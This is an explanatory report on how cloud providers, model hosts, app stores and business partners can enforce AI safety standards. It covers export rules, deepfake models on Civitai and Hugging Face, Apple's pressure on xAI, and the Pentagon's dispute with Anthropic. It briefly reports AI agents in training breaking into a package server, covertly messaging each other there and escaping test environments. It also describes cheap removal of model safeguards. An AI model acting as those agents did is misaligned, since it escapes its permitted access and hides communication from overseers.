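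Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which keeps data sealed off while a chip works on it, will eventually let customers prove facts about their work, such as that they ran a particular test, without revealing secrets. This needs more research, and proof that a developer ran a test would not show that the test was any good.

Even a developer with full access to its own systems can miss serious problems. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into a server that supplied software packages, and soon they were using it to leave messages for one another. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this on July 4, eight weeks after the first attack. A company that only rented out the machines would have been much less likely to notice.

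### Two proposals for using providers as gatekeepers

In 2023, no American law required cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks modeled on those of banks. The government would set a threshold, measured in total computing operations, high enough to exempt most customers. Providers would check the identity of anyone above it, keep records, look for signs of fraud and report customers who matched a government description of high-risk users. The government could then order a provider to cut a customer off.

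The threshold should make these checks less likely to drive out small customers than the banks' checks were. But the government would have to keep revising it, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Providers would also have to cooperate to catch customers who split their work among several providers, so Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on how much information antitrust law lets competitors share.

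Egan and Heim also hoped the scheme would help the government check whether leading developers were keeping their voluntary safety promises. The later paper, by Heim, Egan and others, gives reason to doubt that it could help much. A provider's records can show that a developer has trained a model large enough to need safety tests, but someone else would have to check whether the tests took place.

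Heim and colleagues would give providers four roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the data center and the models in it | Stop thieves from copying a model |
| Record keeper | Keep basic data about customers and their use of chips | Help investigators trace a model after an accident |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some of what they report | Confirm that a developer has reported a very large training run |
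| Enforcer | Limit or refuse service | Refuse to run an unlicensed model, or shut down one that spreads like a computer worm |

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers' checks on their customers to air travel, where the law requires airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse to let people board. They want compute providers to have legal duties too, so their scheme would not depend on a provider fearing for its reputation.

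Privacy is one objection, since companies that rent computers for confidential work may not want their provider to study it. Heim and colleagues answer that providers could do much of the checking with data they already collect for billing. Foreign governments might still distrust an American cloud company that reports to Washington. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential.

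The scheme could also strengthen a few very large companies. Competition authorities in the US and Britain were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers when the paper came out. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because the duties would cover only providers with large AI data centers and customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. These limits address the cost to small companies fairly well, but they do less to restrain large ones, because a cloud company with an official duty to cut off unsafe developers could use that duty as an excuse to cut off a rival.

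### What became law before November 2026

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, using details such as names, addresses and means of payment. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help hackers. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement.

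The proposal would have missed American developers, including most of the leading ones, so Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers.

The Biden administration also issued a broad export rule in its last days. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), the rule sometimes required a compute provider to ask whether a customer planned to export the model it was training, and to apply for a license if necessary. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

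The first requirements to take effect came in a rule that loosened export controls. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider applications to sell China the H200 and similar chips case by case, after rejecting nearly all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, several of which concern people who would use the chips over the internet.

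To sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia must describe to the Commerce Department how that company checks its own customers. It must also list the remote customers the company expects to have that are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, and verify that the company will not rent the chips to military or intelligence users. The cloud company also may not share the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make a trained model work) with anyone not named in the license application. Nvidia therefore has to vouch for its customer's customers, much as an acquirer answers for its merchants.

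The limit on transferring model weights resembles a safety standard for releasing models, but its purpose is to keep the weights from particular users. A model could meet every condition without any safety testing.

The rule requires an independent laboratory to test the chips and confirm they are no more powerful than the seller has stated. The laboratory may have no financial interest in the sale except its fee, and the department can disqualify it at any time. The laboratory therefore has more reason to be strict than card-security assessors do, because merchants choose their own assessors. A government could use the same arrangement for safety tests of AI models, though a chip's speed is much easier to measure than a model's safety.

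### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often lawfully rent them in another country. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

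A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 greatly narrowed that exception. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The connection makes sense because Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation, also rents out computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for some shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centers. The seller needs one if it knows that the data center will use the chips to supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. If the data center takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a license. The seller must therefore investigate the data center,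 the data center must investigate its customers, and both must look for hidden Chinese ownership.

The rule applies above a total score of 12 million, measured in the same way as the chip scores in the export controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

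or 94 servers with eight chips each. Leading developers use far more than this.

Data centers that work together as one system count as a single site. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers would apparently stay below the limit at each, and no provider would necessarily know about the other four. The company would, however, find it difficult to train one large model across five unconnected sites.

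The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online store. To rely on this exemption, a provider has to find out who owns the customer and what the customer is doing with the chips. The provider's own records may not be enough to confirm how the chips are used, so it might have to trust the customer's description.

Providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Such restrictions could be a more serious threat than a fine. A provider that earned a tenth of its profit from a Chinese customer would risk the rest too, because it could not compete for long without new chips.

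The Commerce Department also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. This gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to watch their own data centers. Morrison Foerster notes that the department made debatable claims about the legality of earlier deals involving remote access, so providers may have to worry about those deals too.

By early December, the rule was too new to judge by its results. Its customer checks could be useful for a safety standard, because a regulator would also need to know who is renting large amounts of computing power. But the rule concerns nationality and ownership, so a provider can obey it while renting chips to a reckless developer from a permitted country.

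### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli intelligence unit

The clearest case of a large provider responding to blame involves surveillance rather than export controls. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several employees.

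Microsoft also hired outside lawyers to investigate. On September 25, Smith announced that the company had stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data and had relied on its own business records, including financial statements and emails. Those records confirmed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, but they did not show what the storage contained, which journalists learned from inside sources. In May, before the Guardian's story, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

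No law had forced Microsoft to act, so this looks much more like reputational contagion than anything Nvidia did. Employees were an important part of the pressure, and a company that competes hard for engineers has to take them seriously. But Microsoft kept working for other parts of the Israeli military, and the cut-off may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center within days of the first story, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

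### Google suspends Railway by mistake

Cutting off a customer is so easy that a provider can do it by accident. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software, according to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Railway's control panel and part of its network stopped working. The failure then spread to software Railway ran on other companies' machines, because those machines depended on network information stored at Google.

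TechRadar reports that the suspension was part of an automated sweep that also hit other customers without warning, and that Google lifted it within nine minutes. But Railway took about eight hours to restore its services, according to The Stack. Google had not publicly explained the mistake when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage. One Railway customer described making an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

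Google suspended Railway without phoning first, even though Railway was spending about $2 million a month with it. Railway's own customers, who had no contract with Google, also lost service. If a provider enforced safety standards with similar software, a false alarm about one developer could make every hospital and business that used the developer's models lose access to them. Giving the developer a warning and a short time to respond, except in an emergency, would prevent much of this damage.

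The mistake also reduced Google's future influence over Railway, which decided to keep Google's services only as a backup. Other customers may do the same after reading about the outage. A provider that wants customers to take the threat of a cut-off seriously therefore has a reason to cut them off rarely and carefully.

Neither Microsoft nor Google was punishing a breach of an AI safety standard. A provider that objected to a developer's safety record might never say so publicly, because it could raise its prices or decline to renew the contract instead. Either step would protect the provider, but other providers would learn nothing from it.

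### Developers that providers cannot easily refuse

Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, and xAI has also built very large ones, so no outside provider can cut off their access to those machines. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies computing power to itself, but the company would then be verifying its own conduct. A regulator or outside auditor would have to do most of the checking, or a chip maker could refuse to sell the company new chips.

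Developers that do rent compute are often too valuable for a provider to lose. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is worth an average of more than $800 million a month over ten years, over 400 times what Railway was paying Google. An automated system is very unlikely to switch off a customer of that size, and managers who did so would give up a large part of their own sales. Amazon would also lose money as Anthropic's shareholder and reseller.

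Under a long contract, a provider that stopped supplying computing power because a developer skipped safety tests might have to pay damages, unless the contract made safety a condition of service. The developer would probably resist such a condition, particularly if the provider also makes competing models, since inspecting the tests would show a rival some of the developer's most sensitive work.

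Small providers have different reasons to be lenient. They need customers more and have less of a public reputation to protect. Even a small provider could supply a customer with enough computing power to remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, since this takes far less than training one.

### Whether providers are secure themselves

A provider cannot act as the securer that Heim and colleagues describe if its own systems are easy to break into. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, tested providers' security between April and July 2026. In that work, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 groups of servers at 25 neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

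They used ordinary AI models to help look for known weaknesses, some of which had been public for more than three years. At some providers, they could see information about other customers on the same equipment, or break out of their own part of a shared server. In the worst case, they could run commands on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated with two accounts of their own. The exposed information belonged to banks, universities, AI developers and, in one case, a large country's intelligence agency.

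SemiAnalysis rates these providers and sells research about the industry, so it benefits when its tests attract attention. But the providers' fixes suggest the weaknesses were real. The tests covered only companies that had agreed to supply servers, and others may be less secure.

Leading developers already protect themselves from careless providers. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole machines with none of the provider's software on them, and generally give the provider only limited, read-only access. This is sensible security, but it means providers see the least of what their most important customers are doing. Any scheme that gave providers more access to check on safety would also give hackers another way in.

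Pressure got the providers to improve. Nanos and colleagues gave each provider 90 days to fix its problems before publication. When a provider ignored them, responded slowly or became hostile, the researchers told its current and prospective customers and its investors. They say this worked every time, and that no provider missed the deadline. So even a company unknown to the general public can have a reputation to protect among its customers and investors.

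In this case, though, customers pressured a supplier to protect their own data. A developer would be unlikely to leave a compute provider for asking too few questions about the developer's safety tests.

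## Model hosts, app stores and the models they carry

Model hosts and app stores handle a developer's finished product, so they can test what a model does, whereas a company that only rents out machines usually cannot.

Hugging Face and Civitai, which mostly hosts image models, offer models as files to download. Both sites also let people use models without downloading them, Hugging Face through its browser-based "Spaces" and Civitai through its own image generator. A cloud catalog such as Amazon's Bedrock keeps the model on its own machines and sends customers only the model's answers. An app store supplies only an app, which usually connects to a model on the developer's servers.

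| Service | What it can withdraw | What users still have |
|---|---|---|
| Library of downloadable models | The model's page and file | Every copy they have downloaded |
| Service that runs models | Use of the model, at once | The same model on other services |
| App store | New downloads and updates | Apps on their phones, and the developer's website |

A downloaded model works without the host, and anyone who has it can pass it on. The website Pirate Face offers open models as torrents, which users download from one another's computers instead of a central server. A torrent stops working if nobody keeps sharing it, so the site's promise that nobody can ever take the models down is partly exaggerated.

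### Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face

Most of the evidence on what hosts remove concerns sexual images of real people, not safety testing. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity," meaning they depict a particular person. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. One model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

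Four in five of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing image model something new, such as one person's face. Some creators needed only 20 photographs, and according to an online tutorial, they could get results in 15 minutes on a good home computer. The researchers did not generate any images, and creators had tagged only 14.5 percent of the models "sexy," so the download counts don't measure how many sexual images people made.

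Hawkins and colleagues also labeled 15,349 versions of two popular families of image models by hand. About 18 percent of the versions on Civitai were meant to depict real people, compared with 4 percent on Hugging Face. Across both sites, 96 percent of the deepfake models targeted women.

The sites' rules may partly explain the difference between them. Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people but allowed models that could make them, so a creator could post such a model if its preview images were neither sexual nor suggestive. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Hawkins and colleagues thought its policy also ruled out other models of people who had not consented, but a journalist who read the policy in July 2025 found no explicit ban on them.

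Civitai enforced its rule on children much better. The researchers found no models there for making realistic images of minors. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse images and was removing roughly five to ten models a month.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai sold memberships and a currency called Buzz, which users spent on generating images. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML, a supplier that ran Civitai's image generator on Amazon's servers, had earlier found that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography." The two companies tightened their controls after the press exposed this.

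In early May 2025, Civitai banned some kinds of adult content and further restricted depictions of real people because its card processor had asked for changes, but the processor still ended its service. Civitai announced on May 20 that card payments would stop on May 23, then reported in an update to *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor had withdrawn a day early without warning.

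Civitai then banned all models of real people. It told users that the ban was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished within the week, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai also attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, so payment pressure may not have been the only cause, but the payment companies set the deadline. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and cards the following month. It is unclear whether card payments returned on schedule.

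A competitor, Tensor.Art, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, also under pressure from payment companies, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Creators therefore could not simply move to a similar site.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that more than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face. Civitai had given creators a short time to retrieve their files, and volunteers used the chat service Discord to organize an archive. The volunteers gave the models names such as "Test model," so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website identified each file and linked to it.

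Hugging Face had a good reputation to protect, with Google, Amazon and Nvidia among its investors, but it did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later, journalists sent it a list of offending models, including one that made sexual images resembling a teenage actress. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

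The payment companies got Civitai to change its rules within weeks, after the site had tolerated these models for years. They had less effect on the supply of deepfakes. The reporters found about a tenth of the deleted models on Hugging Face, but nobody can count the copies on people's own computers. The ban probably did most to stop casual users, who would no longer come across the models while browsing.

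### What Hugging Face runs on its own site

A host has less excuse when it runs the model itself. In June 2026, the research group AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, using one simple request and no tricks to ask each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so, according to the group's report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). The group also examined nearly 500 Spaces and found that 3 percent showed signs of checking the images they produced and none checked users' requests.

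To find out what people wanted from such tools, the group set up its own Spaces without advertising them for sexual use. Seventy-three percent of the requests were sexual, and 83 percent of those, or about three in five of all requests, were to undress or sexualize a person.

Politicians reacted within days. France's children's commissioner referred the matter to the European Commission and French authorities, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. In a letter posted by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviewed tools before they went online and how many it had removed. She noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but had said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform.

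A week after its report, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and flagged those able to produce such images. Hugging Face's claim about filtering every request may still be true, but the prototype shows that the company had another option. A host can test a tool before publishing it and after each update, without reading anyone's requests.

### Grok and the app stores

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok was part of X and posted the results there. The privacy group EPIC cites an estimate that Grok made 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children.

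Apple's guidelines forbid "offensive" and "just plain creepy" content, and Google bans apps that distribute non-consensual sexual content. Both had removed "nudifying" apps before, according to NBC News' *Senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok*. In January 2026, three Democratic senators asked the companies to remove X and Grok. They warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores were safer than downloading apps directly, according to *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The warning gave Apple and Google reason to worry about their legal position as well as their reputation.

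Neither company commented at the time, but Apple was already pressing xAI or soon would be. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a January 30 letter in which Apple told the senators what it had done. It had found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines and had demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected the first update because the "changes didn't go far enough." Apple then accepted the next version of X but rejected Grok's, and warned that it might remove Grok before approving a later version.

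This is one of the few cases in which a business partner made a large developer improve a model's safeguards by threatening to stop distributing its app. Apple asked for a plan, examined the result and refused a fix it thought inadequate. Its demand concerned illegal and abusive images, but the same method would also suit a safety standard.

The improvement was partial. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that the number of sexualized deepfakes on X seemed to have fallen a lot by April, but that users could still get similar images by rewording their requests. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a further investigation in June found explicit deepfakes of famous women on Grok. An app store reviews one version of an app, but the developer can change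 the model on its servers at any time, so Apple would have to keep testing Grok to know whether the fix had lasted.

### Whether partners or governments moved first

MacRumors credits Apple with instigating xAI's changes, but xAI faced other pressure in the same weeks. By January 9, X had limited some of Grok's image generation to paying users (MacRumors, *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*, 2026). That month, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British government said it would outlaw nudification tools (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12.

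It is unclear whether Apple's first demand came before or after these steps. One of xAI's changes, blocking image generation in certain countries, looks more like a response to local governments than to Apple, whose objections were not limited to those countries. But Apple's second rejection probably explains why xAI had to go further than it first intended.

No app store, card network or major advertiser is publicly known to have left xAI or X over the images. EPIC joined a coalition that accused leading technology and finance companies of ignoring formal requests to act. The public outcry did not drive users away either. On the day the senators' letter became news, Grok was the fourth most popular app in Apple's store, and Molla noted in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings* that it had risen during the scandal. Partners who saw those rankings had little reason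 to expect that their own customers would punish them for staying.

Regulators have been slow too. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open in October, with no provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a platform. With such an order, a payment company would not have to decide alone whether to drop a large customer.

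The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found a failure closer to a breach of a safety standard. EU law already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its services, yet none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Anyone who read the reports could have noticed the omission without access to xAI's code or tests.

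Civitai conceded more than xAI did. It depended on card payments, and the companies that might restore them wanted a simple rule they could check by looking at the site. xAI could still reach people through its website if Apple removed the Grok app, and Apple would have angered millions of Grok's users by removing it. Apple settled for better safeguards without requiring xAI to drop image editing.

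Size is probably only part of the explanation. The coalition that EPIC joined says the app stores still offered dozens of nudifying apps, most of them presumably from small developers with no power over Apple or Google. These apps may have escaped removal because nobody had drawn attention to them. Apple acted on Grok during a worldwide scandal, and Hugging Face removed models after journalists sent it their addresses.

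### Whether restrictions drive models out of sight

Some researchers doubt that hosts should restrict open models much. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that if people lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative, many will turn to informal channels, foreign providers or their own computers, where nobody can monitor them. Countries without large data centers would lose one of their few ways to build their own AI systems. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run the models, though that would do little about older chips already in use.

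Restricting downloads also doesn't guarantee that a model's safeguards stay in place. In earlier work that Gomes cites, researchers used OpenAI's own customization service to remove the safeguards from a model that nobody could download. They did it by training the model on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Civitai's case partly supports Gomes. The deleted models moved to a host that policed them less, under names that hid their purpose. Before the ban, a researcher could count them by searching for a tag, but afterwards a journalist needed the volunteers' website and a list from two academics to find them.

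But hiding the models also made them harder for ordinary users to find, and a host can help without eliminating every copy. It can slow the spread by keeping dangerous models out of its search results, refusing to run them and blocking known files. Civitai identified each model by its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. An exact copy has the same hash whatever its name, so Hugging Face could have checked new uploads against the hashes of files Civitai had deleted. An uploader can defeat this check by changing the file slightly, but many people would not bother.

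Labels can help too, as long as uploaders have no reason to lie. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site carried more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored," which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. This is the evidence most directly related to AI safety standards, because many developers' safety plans depend on those safeguards. Hugging Face took down one model that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but left many others up.

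A host could easily enforce a ban on the tags, but creators could evade it by calling their files "Test model", as the Civitai volunteers did. The tagged models also have legitimate uses, such as security research. A host might do better to keep the tags and restrict only the most capable models. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the host an owner with a more valuable reputation, but Nvidia's response to chip smuggling suggests that blame alone may not make it stricter.

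### Whether a host could require safety tests

A host could refuse to publish a model until the developer submitted a safety report. It could easily check that the report covered the required subjects. If an independent tester signed the report and included the model file's fingerprint, the host could also confirm that the developer had uploaded the same model the tester examined. Otherwise, a developer could submit a good report on one version and publish another.

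The host could also run some tests itself. AI Forensics' prototype suggests that this is practical for a narrow question, such as whether a tool will undress someone in a photograph. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and much more time. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. If an automatic test cost 10 cents and an expert evaluation cost $10,000, testing two million models would cost $200,000 with automatic tests and $20 billion with experts. A host would therefore have to reserve expert evaluations for the few unusually capable models.

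For a downloadable model, the tester would also have to try removing the safeguards, because users can do the same. If the tester only checked that the model refused dangerous requests, they would learn little about what it could do after a few minutes of extra training. A service that runs the model on its own machines has an easier task, since it can keep the safeguards in place and stop serving the model if it fails a later test.

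Many of the people who upload modified models are anonymous volunteers with no money for testing. A strict rule might exclude nearly all of them, including the many whose changes are harmless, such as teaching a small model a new language. The host could accept the original developer's report for minor changes, but removing safeguards is also technically a minor change, so the host would at least have to repeat a cheap automatic test on each new version.

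## What partners did when leading AI developers were called unsafe

Three events in 2026 tested whether large companies would stop working with a leading AI developer that someone has called unsafe. In March, the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June, the government restricted two of Anthropic's new models after Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned officials about a weakness in one of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other systems.

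### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of preventing any use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

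In fall 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude available "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's demand.

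Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The following week, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive purchases to protect its systems from threats such as sabotage.

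Hegseth's declaration resembled secondary sanctions because it threatened companies that had no part in the dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Amazon and Google also rent computing power to Anthropic, and each owned at least 10 percent of its stock in April, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). If all three had followed the declaration literally, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing power and nearly half its revenue. Such a ban would be "a death blow," according to a warning quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*.

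### Who left and who stayed

Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other companies' language models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single provider (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Some other defense contractors told their employees to switch to alternatives such as OpenAI's models. One Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the Pentagon's designation.

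Anthropic's biggest partners stayed with it. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that Microsoft could offer Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also kept selling it outside defense work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

The cost of staying with Anthropic depended heavily on how the lawyers read the designation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company makes $2 billion a year in profit from the military and $1 billion from Anthropic, including $20 million from selling Claude for military work. If it expects the government to enforce a complete ban, it should give up the $1 billion to protect the $2 billion. If the ban covers only military work, the company can protect the $2 billion by giving up just the $20 million.

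The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's ban. Amodei said the Pentagon's notice applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. The law firm Venable, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, compared Hegseth's ban to the American rule against Huawei equipment, which also covers contractors' private business. Congress had explicitly authorized the Huawei rule, but there was no similar authorization for Hegseth's ban. The government later conceded in court that his order to contractors had no legal basis.

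Anthropic's business kept growing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports that in early March the company was on course for almost $20 billion in annual revenue and was valued at $380 billion. By May its valuation had reached $965 billion. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* reports that its revenue from businesses rose after the designation, and that more companies buying AI for the first time were choosing it over OpenAI. Anthropic said more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, which O'Brien and Toropin attribute to sympathy with its moral stance.

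Anthropic faced legal exposure and government punishment, but its refusal seems to have improved its reputation with many customers. Its revenue had already more than doubled since late 2025, though, so it would probably have kept growing without the dispute.

The full ban also lasted less than a month. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the government from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the two designations. Before then, many defense contractors had been looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing the government, but the government offered no evidence against these figures.

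### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon used two laws. On August 27, Lin ruled in its favor on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. She also held that the law in her case was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. On March 4, a senior Pentagon official had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

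A week after Lin's ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the military and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The second designation was still in force because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had refused in April to suspend it (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

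On September 25, that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority looked at what a supplier does, not why. A company can therefore be a supply-chain risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that under this reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

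On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

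### When the offense is keeping a safety restriction

The Pentagon's main complaint was that Anthropic would not remove two limits on how the military could use Claude. It did not accuse Anthropic of skipping a safety test or releasing a dangerous model. In court, the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The threat to Anthropic's partners therefore pressured Anthropic to weaken a safety standard.

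OpenAI added to that pressure when it announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems in Anthropic's place, hours after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy." A developer that imposes such limits now risks losing the contract to a rival within a day and having the government threaten its suppliers and customers.

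A public list of prohibited clients helped banks act together against Russia's suppliers, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic gave contractors a similarly clear signal. But when banks or contractors follow a list, the fairness of the result depends on whoever writes it. The New York diamond club let dealers argue their case before arbitrators before it punished them, while Anthropic learned of its punishment from social media and did not see the full reasons until after it had sued. If companies must drop partners labeled "unsafe", a government or large customer that controls the label could therefore use it against the most cautious developer.

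The appeals court's ruling also creates a problem for suppliers that want to write safety requirements into their contracts. A cloud company that barred the Pentagon from using its machines for a certain kind of untested AI could face the same designation as Anthropic. It might leave the clause out of its government contracts, or out of all its contracts.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

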